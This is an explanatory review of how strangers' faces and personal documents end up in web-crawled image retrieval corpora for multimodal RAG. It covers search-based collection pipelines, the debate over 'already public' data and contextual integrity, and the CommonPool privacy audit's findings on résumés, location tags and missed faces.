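# Privacy risks of web-crawled photographs in retrieval corpora

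## What a retrieval corpus is, and how strangers' faces get into one

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI model looks up items in an outside collection, called the retrieval corpus, and uses them to write its answer. Some corpora hold only text, while others also hold photographs for multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Curators, the people who decide what goes into a corpus, often fill it from the public web by running searches and downloading the results.

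Many web photographs show people, some of whom posed and others who just happened to be in the frame. Probably few of them agreed to become reference material for an AI system, and their pictures may come with a name, an address or a location attached. Researchers have taken most of their measurements on this from large training datasets or test systems, so any figure needs a note saying which dataset or system it came from.

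### From photograph to answer

Suppose a curator building a corpus for questions about landmarks wants a picture of a clock tower in a market square. An image search turns up a photograph on a travel blog. The tower fills the middle of the frame, and at the lower left a woman is walking past with a shopping bag, her face towards the camera. The curator saves the image, its caption ("The clock tower on market day") and the address of the page. The woman's face is an incidental face, one that appears in a photograph collected for another reason.

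An encoder then turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar items. A common choice is CLIP, a neural network that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP encodes the whole picture, so the woman, her bag and the tower all contribute to the embedding. The text gets an embedding as well, and systems store the two differently. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, a study of privacy leaks from test systems, stored both embeddings and linked them to the same entry. The system in *M$^3$-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pictures, adds the embedding of an article's summary to that of its image and stores the sum, which did better in preliminary tests than either embedding alone.

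The embeddings go into an index, a searchable store in which each one points back to its image and text. Now a user uploads a holiday snap of the same tower and asks when it was built. The encoder turns the snap into an embedding too, and the retriever ranks the stored images by how close they lie to it. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) gives the usual rule:

$$R(I_q,k)=\operatorname{top-}k_{\,i\in[1,N]}\ \cos\big(\phi(I_q),\phi(I_i)\big), \qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

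Here $I_q$ is the user's image, $I_1$ to $I_N$ are the images in the corpus, and $\phi$ is the encoder. The system computes the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and every stored embedding, and returns the $k$ images with the highest scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, a query at (1, 0) would score 0.8 against a tower photograph at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against a beach photograph at (0, 1).

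Some systems rank by straight-line distance instead, as Zhang and colleagues did by default. If every embedding has length 1, this gives the same order as ranking by cosine, because the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. The radiology system in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) can also scale its embeddings to length 1 and use the inner product, which then equals the cosine.

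The formula has no minimum score, so unless the designer adds one, a query that matches nothing well still retrieves $k$ images, and the photograph of the woman with the bag could be among them. A user can also reach her picture in more than one way. If text and images share an embedding space, as in the system that *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes, a typed description can retrieve a photograph, and the user can describe the passer-by instead of the tower. *ManuRAG* (2026), a system for questions about manufacturing, also collects any image that a retrieved passage of text refers to. A system designed that way could retrieve her photograph because of the words around it on the page.

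Last, the system adds the retrieved images and texts to the user's question and passes them to the multimodal model, which writes the answer. The model usually receives the whole image. A system could convert each image into a written description first, but *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval* counts the resulting loss of information as a drawback. That loss might protect a passer-by in the photograph, since a description of a clock tower is unlikely to mention her. The systems that *Walking the Embedding Space* examines instead give the user an image as the output.

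Nobody decided to include the woman. The curator chose the photograph for its tower, the retriever ranked images by similarity, and she was included because she was in the photograph.

### Searching a picture and training on it

The same photograph could instead have gone into a training dataset. In training, developers run a model on a huge number of examples and gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The clock-tower picture would have a slight influence on many weights, mixed with the influence of all the other examples. The developers could then delete the picture and the model would still run. The model would contain no entry for the woman that anyone could look up and delete.

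A retrieval corpus stores each picture as an entry with its text and embeddings. The operator can delete the entry so that later queries don't return it, although this doesn't remove copies held elsewhere. Until then, the exact picture stays available. Models also sometimes reproduce training images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that extracted over a thousand of them from image generators. But an attacker can extract only the images a model happened to memorise, while a retrieval system is designed to return stored pictures.

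Whether a collection is a retrieval corpus depends on how it is used, and the same collection can be used for both training and retrieval. LAION-5B, a set of five billion image-text pairs for training, came with a tool called CLIP retrieval that let anyone search its images by typing text. Its developers argued that people could use the tool to find their own pictures and ask for removal. Hong and colleagues point out that people could use it equally well to gather information about somebody else. The public website has since closed, but people can still use the code to run the tool on their own machines.

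Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a training dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. They found unblurred faces, identity documents and résumés, even though the dataset's curators had applied automatic face blurring. A retrieval curator who draws on the same public web, keeps the captions and relies on similar filters has no good reason to expect a corpus free of such material. The audit's findings about the presence of this material and the filters' failures are therefore directly relevant to retrieval corpora.

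However, multiplying a CommonPool percentage by the size of another corpus gives a poorly supported estimate, because the two may have been collected differently. CommonPool was drawn from snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022, gathered with no subject in mind, whereas a landmark corpus starts with landmark queries to a search engine that has already ranked and filtered its results. The landmark corpus probably contains more street scenes and fewer scanned résumés, but this is a guess until someone counts.

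How much checking it is reasonable to ask of a curator also depends on the size of the collection. Nobody can look through 12.8 billion pictures, but a small team could get through the 10,539 captioned web photographs in Zhang and colleagues' test corpus in a few days. A face missed in a training set may never surface again, while a single query may bring up one missed in a retrieval corpus.

### Six parties to one photograph

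Hong and colleagues separate the roles that people play as an image travels from a website to an AI system. Six of them matter for the clock tower photograph. The woman is the data subject, the person the information is about. A tourist took the photograph, and the travel blog's editor uploaded it. A hosting company runs the site and sets the terms for automated copying. The curator put the picture in the corpus, and a user is asking about towers.

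These roles can overlap. Someone who posts a self-portrait on a personal website is subject, photographer, uploader and host at once, and can quickly take the picture down. The passer-by is only the subject, so she has no control over the file and may not know that the photograph exists. The curator has the address of the page but probably not her name, and so could not easily ask her permission.

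A photographer's permission also doesn't replace the permission of the person photographed. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog note in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that copyright normally belongs to the photographer, not the person photographed. The tourist can therefore license the picture of the tower to anyone without the woman's consent.

When many parties handle an image, each can easily pass responsibility to another. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's developers answered that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". It was true that they weren't hosting the images, since LAION had released web addresses and captions without the pictures. The operator of a retrieval corpus that stores the image files could not give the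 same answer.

### The argument over pictures that are already public

The most common defence of collecting such photographs is that they were already public. Solove and Hartzog list companies that have relied on it, including OpenAI and Clearview AI. Clearview took more than three billion images from the web to build a face recognition system. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who opposes the defence, gave one of the clearest statements of its serious philosophical version in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998). She called it the "knock-down" argument because it had so regularly ended the discussion.

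According to this argument, if you walk through town in a red sweater, you show everyone that you were there and what you wore. The information is neither intimate nor sensitive, so even a modest competing interest can outweigh your wish to withhold it. You made no effort to hide it and cannot reasonably expect to take it back. Above all, a right to take it back would be a right to control what other people may look at, remember, talk about and perhaps profit from. Even firm defenders of privacy have conceded that it cannot include a right to go unseen on a crowded street.

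The argument is, if anything, stronger for photographs. Street photographers have always caught strangers in the frame, and requiring every passer-by's consent would leave few pictures of public places. The search engine already shows the clock-tower photograph to anyone who types in the tower's name, so it is fair to ask what a corpus adds. Automatic collection is also not wrong in itself. Solove and Hartzog criticize it severely, but they accept that it makes the web searchable and serves archives, researchers and journalists, and that a general ban would do real damage.

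Nissenbaum replies by asking what exactly the person in the red sweater gave away. Shoppers accept that others in the supermarket will see into their trolleys, but they have not thereby agreed to let strangers record the contents, sell the record and model their behaviour from it. Exposing something to view does not mean yielding control over it. The law already makes this distinction elsewhere. For example, an author can publish a book without giving up the copyright.

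Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient tells a doctor things that would be out of place in an employer's file, and such norms also apply to facts that are not intimate. The theory requires both the gathering and the spreading of information to fit the context and its norms (Nissenbaum, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis lists the five things the theory examines in any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the norms governing its transfer. A flow that breaks the established norms is suspect, but it may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values.

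The recipients and the norms change with the setting, even when the picture stays the same. In the market square, the recipients are the other people there, and the norm is roughly that they glance and forget. On the blog, they are readers interested in travel. In the corpus, they are whoever queries the system, for whatever reason, for as long as the entry lasts.

A second reply appeals to practical obscurity, the protection that information has when it is scattered, fleeting or hard to find. Nissenbaum illustrates it with a murder suspect in a detective novel who was jogging in Central Park at the time of the crime. Hundreds of people saw him, but none of them noticed him, so he has no alibi. Paper records were similarly obscure, because anyone could read them but only by travelling to the courthouse and searching by hand. The US Supreme Court has recognised a privacy interest in that kind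 of obscurity. Gathering scattered items into one searchable place removes the protection, even though it reveals no new facts. Nissenbaum borrows an example from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, in which looking out of your window is harmless, but if all the neighbours pooled notes on what they saw, they would have a detailed profile of everyone on the street.

Contextual integrity requires someone to decide what the context is, a weakness its supporters tend to overlook. Diamantis observes that scholars have likened a search engine to a public library, which makes its users researchers with a claim to confidentiality, but Google could just as plausibly call them consumers of a service. A curator would probably describe the clock-tower photograph as an illustration in a reference work, while the woman in it would describe it as a picture of her shopping. The theory also does not rank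 the values at stake. Diamantis predicts that in court this looseness would favour companies, which can afford to argue every case, and that practices which survived a challenge would in time become the new norm. Nissenbaum recognised part of this danger in 1998. She answered that at least some norms protect things of independent value, such as autonomy and the ability to keep different relationships on different terms, so the fact that people have got used to a practice does not settle whether it is acceptable.

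The two camps are partly talking about different acts. The knock-down argument is very hard to answer as a defence of looking, and of taking the photograph. It is much weaker as a defence of storing the picture where strangers can search it, since that is not something the woman did or invited by crossing a square. (Legislators have not agreed on the point: EU data protection law has no general exemption for public information, while some US state laws have one.)

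The obscurity argument depends on the particular system. The search engine already returns this photograph for the name of the tower, so a corpus used only to answer questions about buildings does little to reduce her obscurity further. She loses a good deal of it if the system also accepts a snapshot of a face as a query, or if the caption gives her name.

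## How images are collected through search engines

The curator in the clock-tower example ran one search and saved one picture. A whole corpus takes hundreds or thousands of searches, so someone has to decide in advance what to search for, how many results to keep and which to discard. Companies rarely publish these decisions. The best accounts come from researchers who built image collections to test AI systems and documented their methods.

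Three teams describe in detail how they collected pictures through ordinary image search. *MRAG-BENCH* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models answer questions better when they can look at retrieved pictures. *Multi-modal Retrieval Augmented Multi-modal Generation* (Ma, Lan and colleagues, 2024) tests systems that answer everyday questions with a mixture of text and pictures. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models remember pictures from earlier in a long conversation, and includes some systems that store the pictures and retrieve them later. These collections are good evidence of how curators work but poor evidence of how often strangers appear in the pictures, because the teams did not count people during collection.

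### Choosing what to search for

Hu and colleagues wanted pictures of objects that had changed in some way, so they built each keyword from an object and a condition, such as "A young kitten image of Himalayan Cat" or "An image of Toyota Camry damaged". They also searched for the object without the condition to get ordinary pictures for comparison. Their published list has more than 150 keywords covering cat breeds, landmarks, cars, keyboards, fruit and vegetables, and none of them describes a person.

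Search results can include people even when the keyword names an object, and the keyword affects how likely this is. A photograph of a browning lime probably shows a hand at most. A photograph of a landmark under construction may show workers on the scaffolding. A photograph of a damaged car may come from an accident scene or a sale listing, with the number plate visible and perhaps the owner standing beside it. These are guesses from the keywords, which a curator could also make before running the search.

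Ren and colleagues expanded a list of about 400 topics into more than 12,000 subtopics. Roughly 40% of the list covers recognisable things such as products and landmarks, 40% everyday activities, and 20% documents. They argue that no topic is "person-centric" because the queries come from the names of topics and things, never from the names of individuals.

Leaving names out of the queries stops the curator from targeting anyone in particular, but it does little to keep people out of the results. The activities searched for include house parties, karaoke rooms and family breakfasts, and these searches will mostly return pictures of people. The objects include licence plates. The documents include bank statements, job offer letters, medical prescriptions, workplace sign-in sheets and phone contact lists, all of which are made to record information about someone. Many of the results for "bank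 statement" are probably blank templates or invented specimens, but it is unknown how many real ones were collected.

Ma and colleagues used questions as search text instead of writing keywords. They took the questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions people had asked online, hoping for a simple explanation. Their test set has 100 questions on each of ten topics, including health, family and relationships, entertainment, and politics. A picture of a person is often a good search result for topics like these. The person's face helps make the picture relevant, so a filter that favours relevant pictures will tend to keep it.

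### Downloading the results

Hu and colleagues collected the comparison pictures with a script that downloaded the top 15 Bing Image Search results for each object. With this method, the curator controls only the query and the cut-off. The search engine ranks the results by criteria it doesn't fully disclose, and the same query a month later may return different photographs, and so may include different strangers.

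Ren and colleagues used iCrawler, an open-source program for downloading image search results in bulk, to collect pictures from general image search instead of commercial stock-photo sites. Stock agencies usually ask for a signed release from a recognisable model before they sell a picture for advertising. General image search covers blogs, shops and family websites, which don't usually ask for releases.

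Ma and colleagues collected images from web pages and from Google Image Search. For each question, they found pages with Google's Custom Search service and converted them to text with Jina AI Reader, keeping the images in their original places. This gave an average of 9.8 pages and 12 images per question. Because page images were sometimes inaccessible, low-quality or too few, the team also ran the question through Google Image Search, which added about three more.

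The web-page route collects pictures because of the page they are on, so it brings in some that nobody searched for and that the curator may not have anticipated. A page that explains migraines may also include the doctor's portrait, a patient's snapshot and a photograph advertising the next article. Later checks will remove some of these.

### Removing duplicates and irrelevant pictures

Popular photographs appear on many websites, so curators look for copies. Ma and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both used perceptual hashing, which shrinks an image, keeps its broad pattern of light and dark, and turns that pattern into a short string of bits, commonly 64. Two copies of one photograph get nearly the same string even if one is smaller or more compressed. The number of bits in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance, and Ren and colleagues used a threshold of 6 to reject near-duplicates.

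Hash checks remove extra copies of a picture but do not remove the people shown in the remaining copy. Two photographs of the same passer-by from different angles have different hashes, so both can stay. MemLens compared hashes only among candidate images for the same question. Across questions, it relied on a register of web addresses, which would not catch the same photograph at a second address.

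Next comes relevance. Ma and colleagues removed images below a certain size and images whose CLIP embedding was too far from that of the question. Ren and colleagues applied a stricter rule with three scores:

$$\text{keep } I \iff s_{\text{CLIP}}(q,I)>0.30 \ \text{ and } \ \big(s_{\text{SigLIP}}(q,I)>\tau_1 \ \text{ or } \ \cos(q,c_I)>\tau_2\big)$$

Here $q$ is the search query and $I$ is the image. SigLIP is another network that matches images with text, and $c_I$ is a caption that a third model, BLIP-2, generated for the image. The last score compares the embeddings of the query and the caption. The cut-offs for the second and third scores are $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. An image must pass the CLIP test and at least one of the others.

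Ren and colleagues then rejected images with watermarks, stock-photo logos, copyright overlays or resolution problems. For receipts, menus and forms, they also used GPT-4V, a multimodal model, to check each image for watermarks.

None of these filters screens for privacy. The photograph of the woman with the shopping bag matches "clock tower on market day" very well and has no watermark, so it passes them all. The filters do remove some pictures of people by accident. A portrait that fills the frame is a poor match for a query about a tower, and a minimum size probably removes many of the small author portraits on web pages. But for a query such as "potluck dinners", relevance filtering favors pictures with people in them because they match best.

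The watermark filter may increase the privacy risk. A stock photograph with a logo across it is likely to show a model who signed a release, and a bank statement with "SAMPLE" printed across it is likely to be invented. Rejecting both leaves a larger share of amateur photographs and possibly of real documents. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, though comparing the rejected images with the accepted ones would be a simple way to do it.

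Human reviewers are better placed to notice people in the images. Hu and colleagues had people discard unsuitable downloads, leaving an average of 5.9 images per question, and then chose five of these by hand. Two experts later checked that the pictures matched. Ren and colleagues ran three rounds of human review to check the usefulness of the evidence images and the quality of the background images. In both projects, the reviewers were looking for pictures that would make a good test. They already had the images open, so recording whether each one showed an identifiable person would have added only a few seconds per picture.

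### What the curator keeps with the picture

For each accepted image, Ren and colleagues recorded the source address, the search query, the time of retrieval, the BLIP-2 caption, the relevance scores and the perceptual hash. They published 4,695 images together with the addresses, queries, times and hashes. Publishing these records helps people audit the collection or find an image to delete, but it also lets any reader trace an image back to its original page, which may include a name.

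Ma and colleagues kept each page's text and images in order, and when their system selects an image, it also fetches the surrounding text. They cleaned the text with patterns that remove content such as web links and advertisements. A caption naming everyone in a group photograph would remain, because the cleaning is meant to preserve such text.

Ma and colleagues also had a model write a detailed description of each image for language models that can't take in pictures. A detailed description of the market square could mention the woman, so a text search for a woman with a shopping bag could find her even though the original caption left her out. Developers have some reason to keep the detail. With less detailed descriptions, the system's score for how many of the important images it included in its answers fell from 75.8 to 73.5 out of 100.

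### Searching while answering

Many newer systems skip the stored corpus and search the live web during the conversation. Chng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseNova-MARS*, describe an agent of this kind, meaning a model that chooses its own steps and uses tools. The user supplies a picture and a question. At each turn the model writes out some reasoning and then takes one of four actions:

- run a text search;
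- run a reverse image search, which uses a picture as the query to find copies, similar pictures and the pages that carry them;
- crop the picture to look closely at one part;
- give the final answer.

The program adds each action's result to a running record, which the model reads on the next turn. The process ends when the model answers or runs out of turns.

Image searches also send personal information out. If an agent runs a reverse image search on a user's holiday photo, the search company receives the photo, including everyone in the background. Cropping can focus the search on one of those people. Chng and colleagues designed their agent for high-resolution pictures in which the important detail is small, and they mention another agent, DeepMMSearch-R1, that uses crops in its image searches. If a crop leaves out a tower and keeps a woman in the background, she becomes the subject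 of the search, whatever the search engine then does with the image.

Live search has advantages for the people pictured. Nobody has to store photographs in advance, and Chng and colleagues criticise fixed retrieval systems for often retrieving more than they need. If the travel blog takes its photograph down and the search engine drops it, later searches will stop returning it, whereas a stored copy would remain. However, no curator looks at the results before they reach the model.

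Training such an agent can also create a stored collection as a by-product. Chng and colleagues began with about 3,000 worked examples, which they made by having Gemini 2.5 Flash solve problems with the tools. Each example records a whole attempt, so any search results it contains become training data. In the next stage, the model attempts each question several times and may well repeat the same searches. A developer can save money and make the runs repeatable by caching the results, including thumbnails. Such a cache is a small, unplanned image corpus that may not have been filtered even for relevance.

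For *CRAG-MM*, a test for assistants on smart glasses, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a fixed imitation of web search, which falls between the two patterns. Its image index has 68,000 pictures of 26,000 things, gathered from open websites such as Wikipedia. Each picture is stored with its URL and a set of facts. The paper's example entry, for a New York skyscraper, includes the street address, the architect and the owner. For text, they sent queries to the Brave search engine and stored 800,000 page URLs with the pages' contents.

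Real search results include irrelevant items, so Wang and colleagues added some to their test. For each picture behind a test question, they added up to 30 lookalikes that show something else, along with further pictures of those other things. This produced about 20 irrelevant items for every relevant one. A fair test of a search system needs some wrong answers, but storing many pictures solely to serve as wrong answers is hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs.

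| Pattern | What remains afterwards | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored corpus, as in Ren and colleagues | Image files, source addresses, search queries and retrieval times | Anyone, if the curator publishes it; otherwise the operator |
| Frozen search, as in Wang and colleagues | An image index with addresses and attached facts, and the text of web pages | Anyone with access to the search tools |
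| Live search, as in Chng and colleagues | The record of the conversation, plus any logs or caches | The operator and the search company, each for its own part |

Publishing a corpus of photographs, like providing the search tool for LAION-5B, lets people look for pictures of themselves but also lets anyone else look for them. When an agent collects images through a search engine instead, the people pictured can't search its logs, and an auditor who repeats its queries may get different results.

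### Collecting fewer people in the first place

The easiest measure is to search for things instead of people, as Hu and colleagues did. This doesn't weaken a system for identifying cars or fruit, but it would weaken one for general questions, because searches that avoid people will work poorly for the family, health and entertainment questions in the test by Ma and colleagues. A curator could also steer the results by adding a word such as "diagram" or "close-up" to the search. Hu and colleagues added "damaged" and "under construction" to theirs, but the effect of such words on the number of people in the results is untested.

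Another option is to keep fewer pictures. Hu and colleagues gave one model, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, between 1 and 20 hand-picked images per question. The first image brought the largest improvement, 5.64 percentage points, and accuracy peaked at ten images. This suggests a corpus may need only a handful of good pictures of each object, though the number depends on the question and the model. In *Visual-RAG*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked about fine details of plants and animals, such as the colour of a flower's stamens. Only about 5% of the pictures showed these details. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 19.4 with one retrieved picture and 53.2 with twenty. For such questions, keeping only a few pictures per species would probably remove the ones that show the answer.

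Curators can also skip the separate image search. When Ma and colleagues left out the pictures from Google Image Search, the average score for how well images fitted and supported the text fell modestly, from 56.1 to 52.4, while the average text score barely changed (88.9 to 88.7). Curators would have to decide whether better illustrations justify collecting three more pictures per question.

Choosing a different source can reduce privacy risks more than adjusting the search. Wu and colleagues used 103,824 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wild organisms. All the photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. A close-up of a beetle rarely includes a passer-by. However, the corpus covers only living things. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that buildings, artworks and news events would not have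 suited their test.

The subject matter protects people here much more than the licence does. This is clear from *DeepImageSearch* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which also used Creative Commons material. Its benchmark, DISBench, contains 109,467 photographs from 57 Flickr users, drawn from the YFCC100M collection. Each user's pictures cover 3.4 years on average and come with times and GPS coordinates. While building the test, the team ran face detection, grouped similar faces to track who reappeared, and had a model describe each person. Portraits and people make up 41.8% of the pictures that are correct answers to the test questions.

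Deng and colleagues wanted such intimate material because they were testing searches through personal albums, where someone might remember a concert by the logo at the venue. Testing this requires connected pictures of one person's life. Removing the people would take away two-fifths of the targets and much of the realism. But the licence came from the photographers, not from the friends and relatives in the pictures. The pictures in these 57 albums, with their faces, dates and places, are arguably more revealing than the same number of unconnected web pictures.

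In 2021 Yuki Asano and colleagues released PASS, a set of about 1.4 million photographs from YFCC100M, using automatic detection and then human checkers to exclude pictures of people. They offered it as a replacement for ImageNet, a standard training dataset, and found that models trained on PASS did about as well on many later tasks. This suggests that leaving people out can work for training, where a model can learn about edges, textures and shapes from almost any pictures. It is weaker evidence for retrieval, because a system can't return a photograph that it doesn't have. For example, a corpus with no people would have few pictures of a popular market square and none that showed it busy.

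Two further sources avoid the web. Curators can commission photographs, as Wang and colleagues did when they recruited people to take about 6,200 pictures for their test questions, mostly with smart glasses. The photographers agree to this use, but Wang and colleagues don't mention bystanders when they describe their instructions to wear the glasses in daily life. Curators can also generate pictures. Ren and colleagues drew artificial clocks and calendars for some of their questions, and they could have done the same for bank statements and contact lists, using invented names. Generated documents might look tidier than real ones and so make the test easier, but that seems a small drawback if it keeps somebody's bank details out of the corpus.

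### What the ethics statements cover

The ethics statements in these papers tend not to discuss the people in the pictures. Ma and colleagues write that their material contains no personally identifiable information, but this claim may cover only text that models generated and human annotators checked, which is the subject of the preceding sentence. If the claim also covers the web images, their description of the collection process includes no step that would support it. They warn that pages from Google may contain hate speech or other harmful content, but do not mention faces.

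Wu and colleagues state that their questions, answers and labels contain no personal information or exact locations. They refer readers to iNaturalist and its dataset for risks from the images. This is reasonable because the team does not redistribute the photographs, and the risk is probably low given the subject.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that working with personal photo collections raises privacy concerns. They respond that their data is publicly licensed, that they followed standard practice, and that the technology is meant to help people search their own albums. In the benchmark, however, researchers search other people's albums, and the response does not discuss the face grouping or the people in the photographs.

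Hu and colleagues include no ethics statement. The photographs of kittens and keyboards may need little discussion, but a sentence about number plates on the damaged cars would have been useful.

Ren and colleagues give the most thorough discussion of privacy. They accept that a query such as "Times Square at dusk" may return photographs that happen to include people, but say that they ran no face-based or identity-based searches and did not ask models to identify anyone. They also promise to remove any image that reveals an identifiable individual within seven days of receiving a report. However, they count documents among the topics that are not about people, and do not address the names and account details that a document can contain. They also describe no check for identifiable people before release, so finding them depends on someone happening to recognise a person in an image.

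## What personal information web-crawled images contain

Curators seldom record who or what is in the pictures they collect, so the evidence comes from later audits. The most thorough is Hong and colleagues' audit of the training dataset CommonPool. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of a retrieval corpus, so anyone assessing one must infer its contents from training datasets, which works better for some kinds of information than for others.

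### How the CommonPool audit worked

CommonPool's curators started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web snapshots. They extracted image addresses and alt-text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images for people who can't see them, then removed images and text that their software flagged as sexual or toxic. As with LAION-5B, they released only the image addresses and captions, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them.

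In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried to download the pictures in their random 0.1% sample, which has 12.8 million entries. They found that 21.4% of the web addresses no longer returned a picture, although the captions were still in the dataset.

The team used PaddleOCR to read the text inside the images. It was the best of four programs they tested, recovering about 68% of the words in 100 images they had transcribed by hand. Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal information, then flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers in the captions and the recovered text. The team also ran simple keyword searches. They then checked flagged entries by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

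The last step was essential, because Presidio made many mistakes. It flagged possible government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text of about 2,800 images, but it often mistook random strings of digits or letters for identity or account numbers. These raw totals are therefore poor estimates of how much personal information the dataset contains.

The confirmed counts, by contrast, are too low. The software missed nearly a third of the words in the test images, the text searches covered only English, and a photograph can reveal personal information without any text. Hong and colleagues therefore present their figures as lower bounds.

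### Identity documents and résumés

The team found pictures of credit cards, passports, US driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates. Some of the credit card pictures showed the holder's full name and the security code. The audit gives examples but no totals, so it shows that these documents got past CommonPool's filters but not how common they are. The harm they could do also varies, since most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities and some of the images showed fake documents, with captions explaining how to generate or buy card numbers.

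Hong and colleagues carefully counted only one kind of document, résumés. They searched the text inside images for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", and excluded obvious filler. This produced 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a downloadable image. After they discarded images that were illegible, clearly invented or not résumés, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and matched 168, accepting a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news item had the same name and at least three of the same details, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year.

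The other 637 could also be real, since many people have no public profile, but a convincing template with an invented name could have passed the first check. The sample probably contains between 168 and 805 real résumés, plus any that the keyword search missed.

The sample was one thousandth of CommonPool, so its 168 matched résumés suggest about 168,000 in the full dataset. The 95% confidence interval is 136,000 to 200,000, and the audit's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is its lower bound.

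Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details. A physical address appeared on 112, and on 11 of those it was labelled as a home address. Many included a photograph or a date of birth, and a few disclosed a disability, a criminal record, or a passport or driving licence number. Some also contained information about other people, including the phone numbers of referees and the birth dates of applicants' children, who, unlike the applicants, had not chosen to publish their information.

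### Copies on a search engine's servers

The audit lists the sources of the 168 matched résumés. The most common was bing.net, the domain Microsoft's search engine uses to serve preview copies in its image results, which supplied 54. Pinterest's image server supplied another 53, and the presentation site SlideShare 27. This is especially relevant to anyone who collects images through search, because nearly a third of these résumés entered the dataset from a search engine's server rather than from the page where someone had posted them.

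A copy of this kind can outlast the original. If a job-seeker deletes a résumé from a personal website, the search engine's preview stays available at a separate address until the search engine drops it. Hong and colleagues list the hosts but don't report whether the original pages were still up, so how often this happens is unknown. They traced one document in detail, a military record showing a US social security number. A social media account in the person's name had posted it, but CommonPool's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the post would have left that copy in place.

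Preview copies also make a corpus harder to maintain. A curator who stores only the preview's address has no direct link to the original page, so they can't easily check whether the page's owner has taken the picture down.

### Names, sensitive facts and children

Hong and colleagues also looked for full names alongside terms for religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They confirmed 142 entries, 139 of which included a human face. One caption names a high school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph for a news article, which is not the same as agreeing to be in an AI dataset.

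This search was exploratory and found only 142 entries among 12.8 million. Many of the entries on race or religion describe public figures for whom the fact is common knowledge. Names are a poor measure of harm to private people, since about 113,000 entries in the sample mention someone from a list of internationally known individuals. The combination of details in an entry matters more than the number of entries, because a face, a full name and a sensitive fact together already form a small profile, which a retrieval system would return all at once.

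The team used three kinds of search to look for children's personal information. One of these, a keyword search of the captions, found birth certificates, passports and a photograph of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. These pictures often came from news articles and blogs, where a parent may well have agreed to publication.

The other searches selected entries by website. About 13,000 entries came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as safe for kids, but the pictures mostly showed toys and cartoons. A third of these entries came from a forum for radio-controlled models. Another 315 entries came from sites in certification schemes for US children's privacy rules. Of these, 14 showed a child's face and 14 included a name.

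Blocking children's websites would do little to keep children's pictures and documents out of a corpus, because these appear on pages written by and for adults.

### Locations inside the image file

A photograph file can also contain Exif metadata, such as the time and place the picture was taken and the camera owner's name. Cameras and phones may add it automatically, and people who upload pictures often don't know it is there. CommonPool's download program extracts this metadata and saves it with each image.

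In the sample, about 102,000 images had a location tag. The download program had garbled the tags' contents, so Hong and colleagues extracted them again from a random 5,000 of these images. Of those tags, 28.6% gave a precise latitude and longitude. Around 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had a full name in the metadata.

The 28.6% figure applies only to images that had a location tag, not to web photographs in general. Of the approximately 10 million images in the sample that downloaded successfully, roughly 1% had a location tag and 0.3%, or about 29,000, had precise coordinates.

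### Counting the faces that blurring missed

CommonPool's face blurring uses a detector called SCRFD, and users can turn the blurring off. To see what SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. SCRFD had found at least one face in about 25,000 of the images, and Rekognition in about 19,000. Both totals include some mistakes and drawings, but probably about a fifth of the images show a face.

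The images of interest were the 1,445 in which Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The team looked at each one. They judged that 854 showed a real human face, 357 showed a drawing or cartoon, and 234 showed no face at all. Scaling the 854 up to the full dataset gives

$$\frac{854}{100{,}000}\times 12.8\ \text{billion}\approx 109\ \text{million images.}$$

A different random sample would have given a slightly different number. The usual interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ images is

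$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.00854$ and $n=100{,}000$, the standard error $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ is about 0.00029. A single 95% interval would use $z=1.96$, but Hong and colleagues widened their intervals because they were estimating several quantities at once. A $z$ of about 2.5 reproduces their published range of 100 to 119 million.

That range covers only sampling error, and there are two reasons to treat the figure as a lower bound. Nobody looked at an image if both detectors missed a face, and the count of 854 excludes images in which SCRFD found one face but missed another. Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 images, so roughly half of the disagreements were of this second kind.

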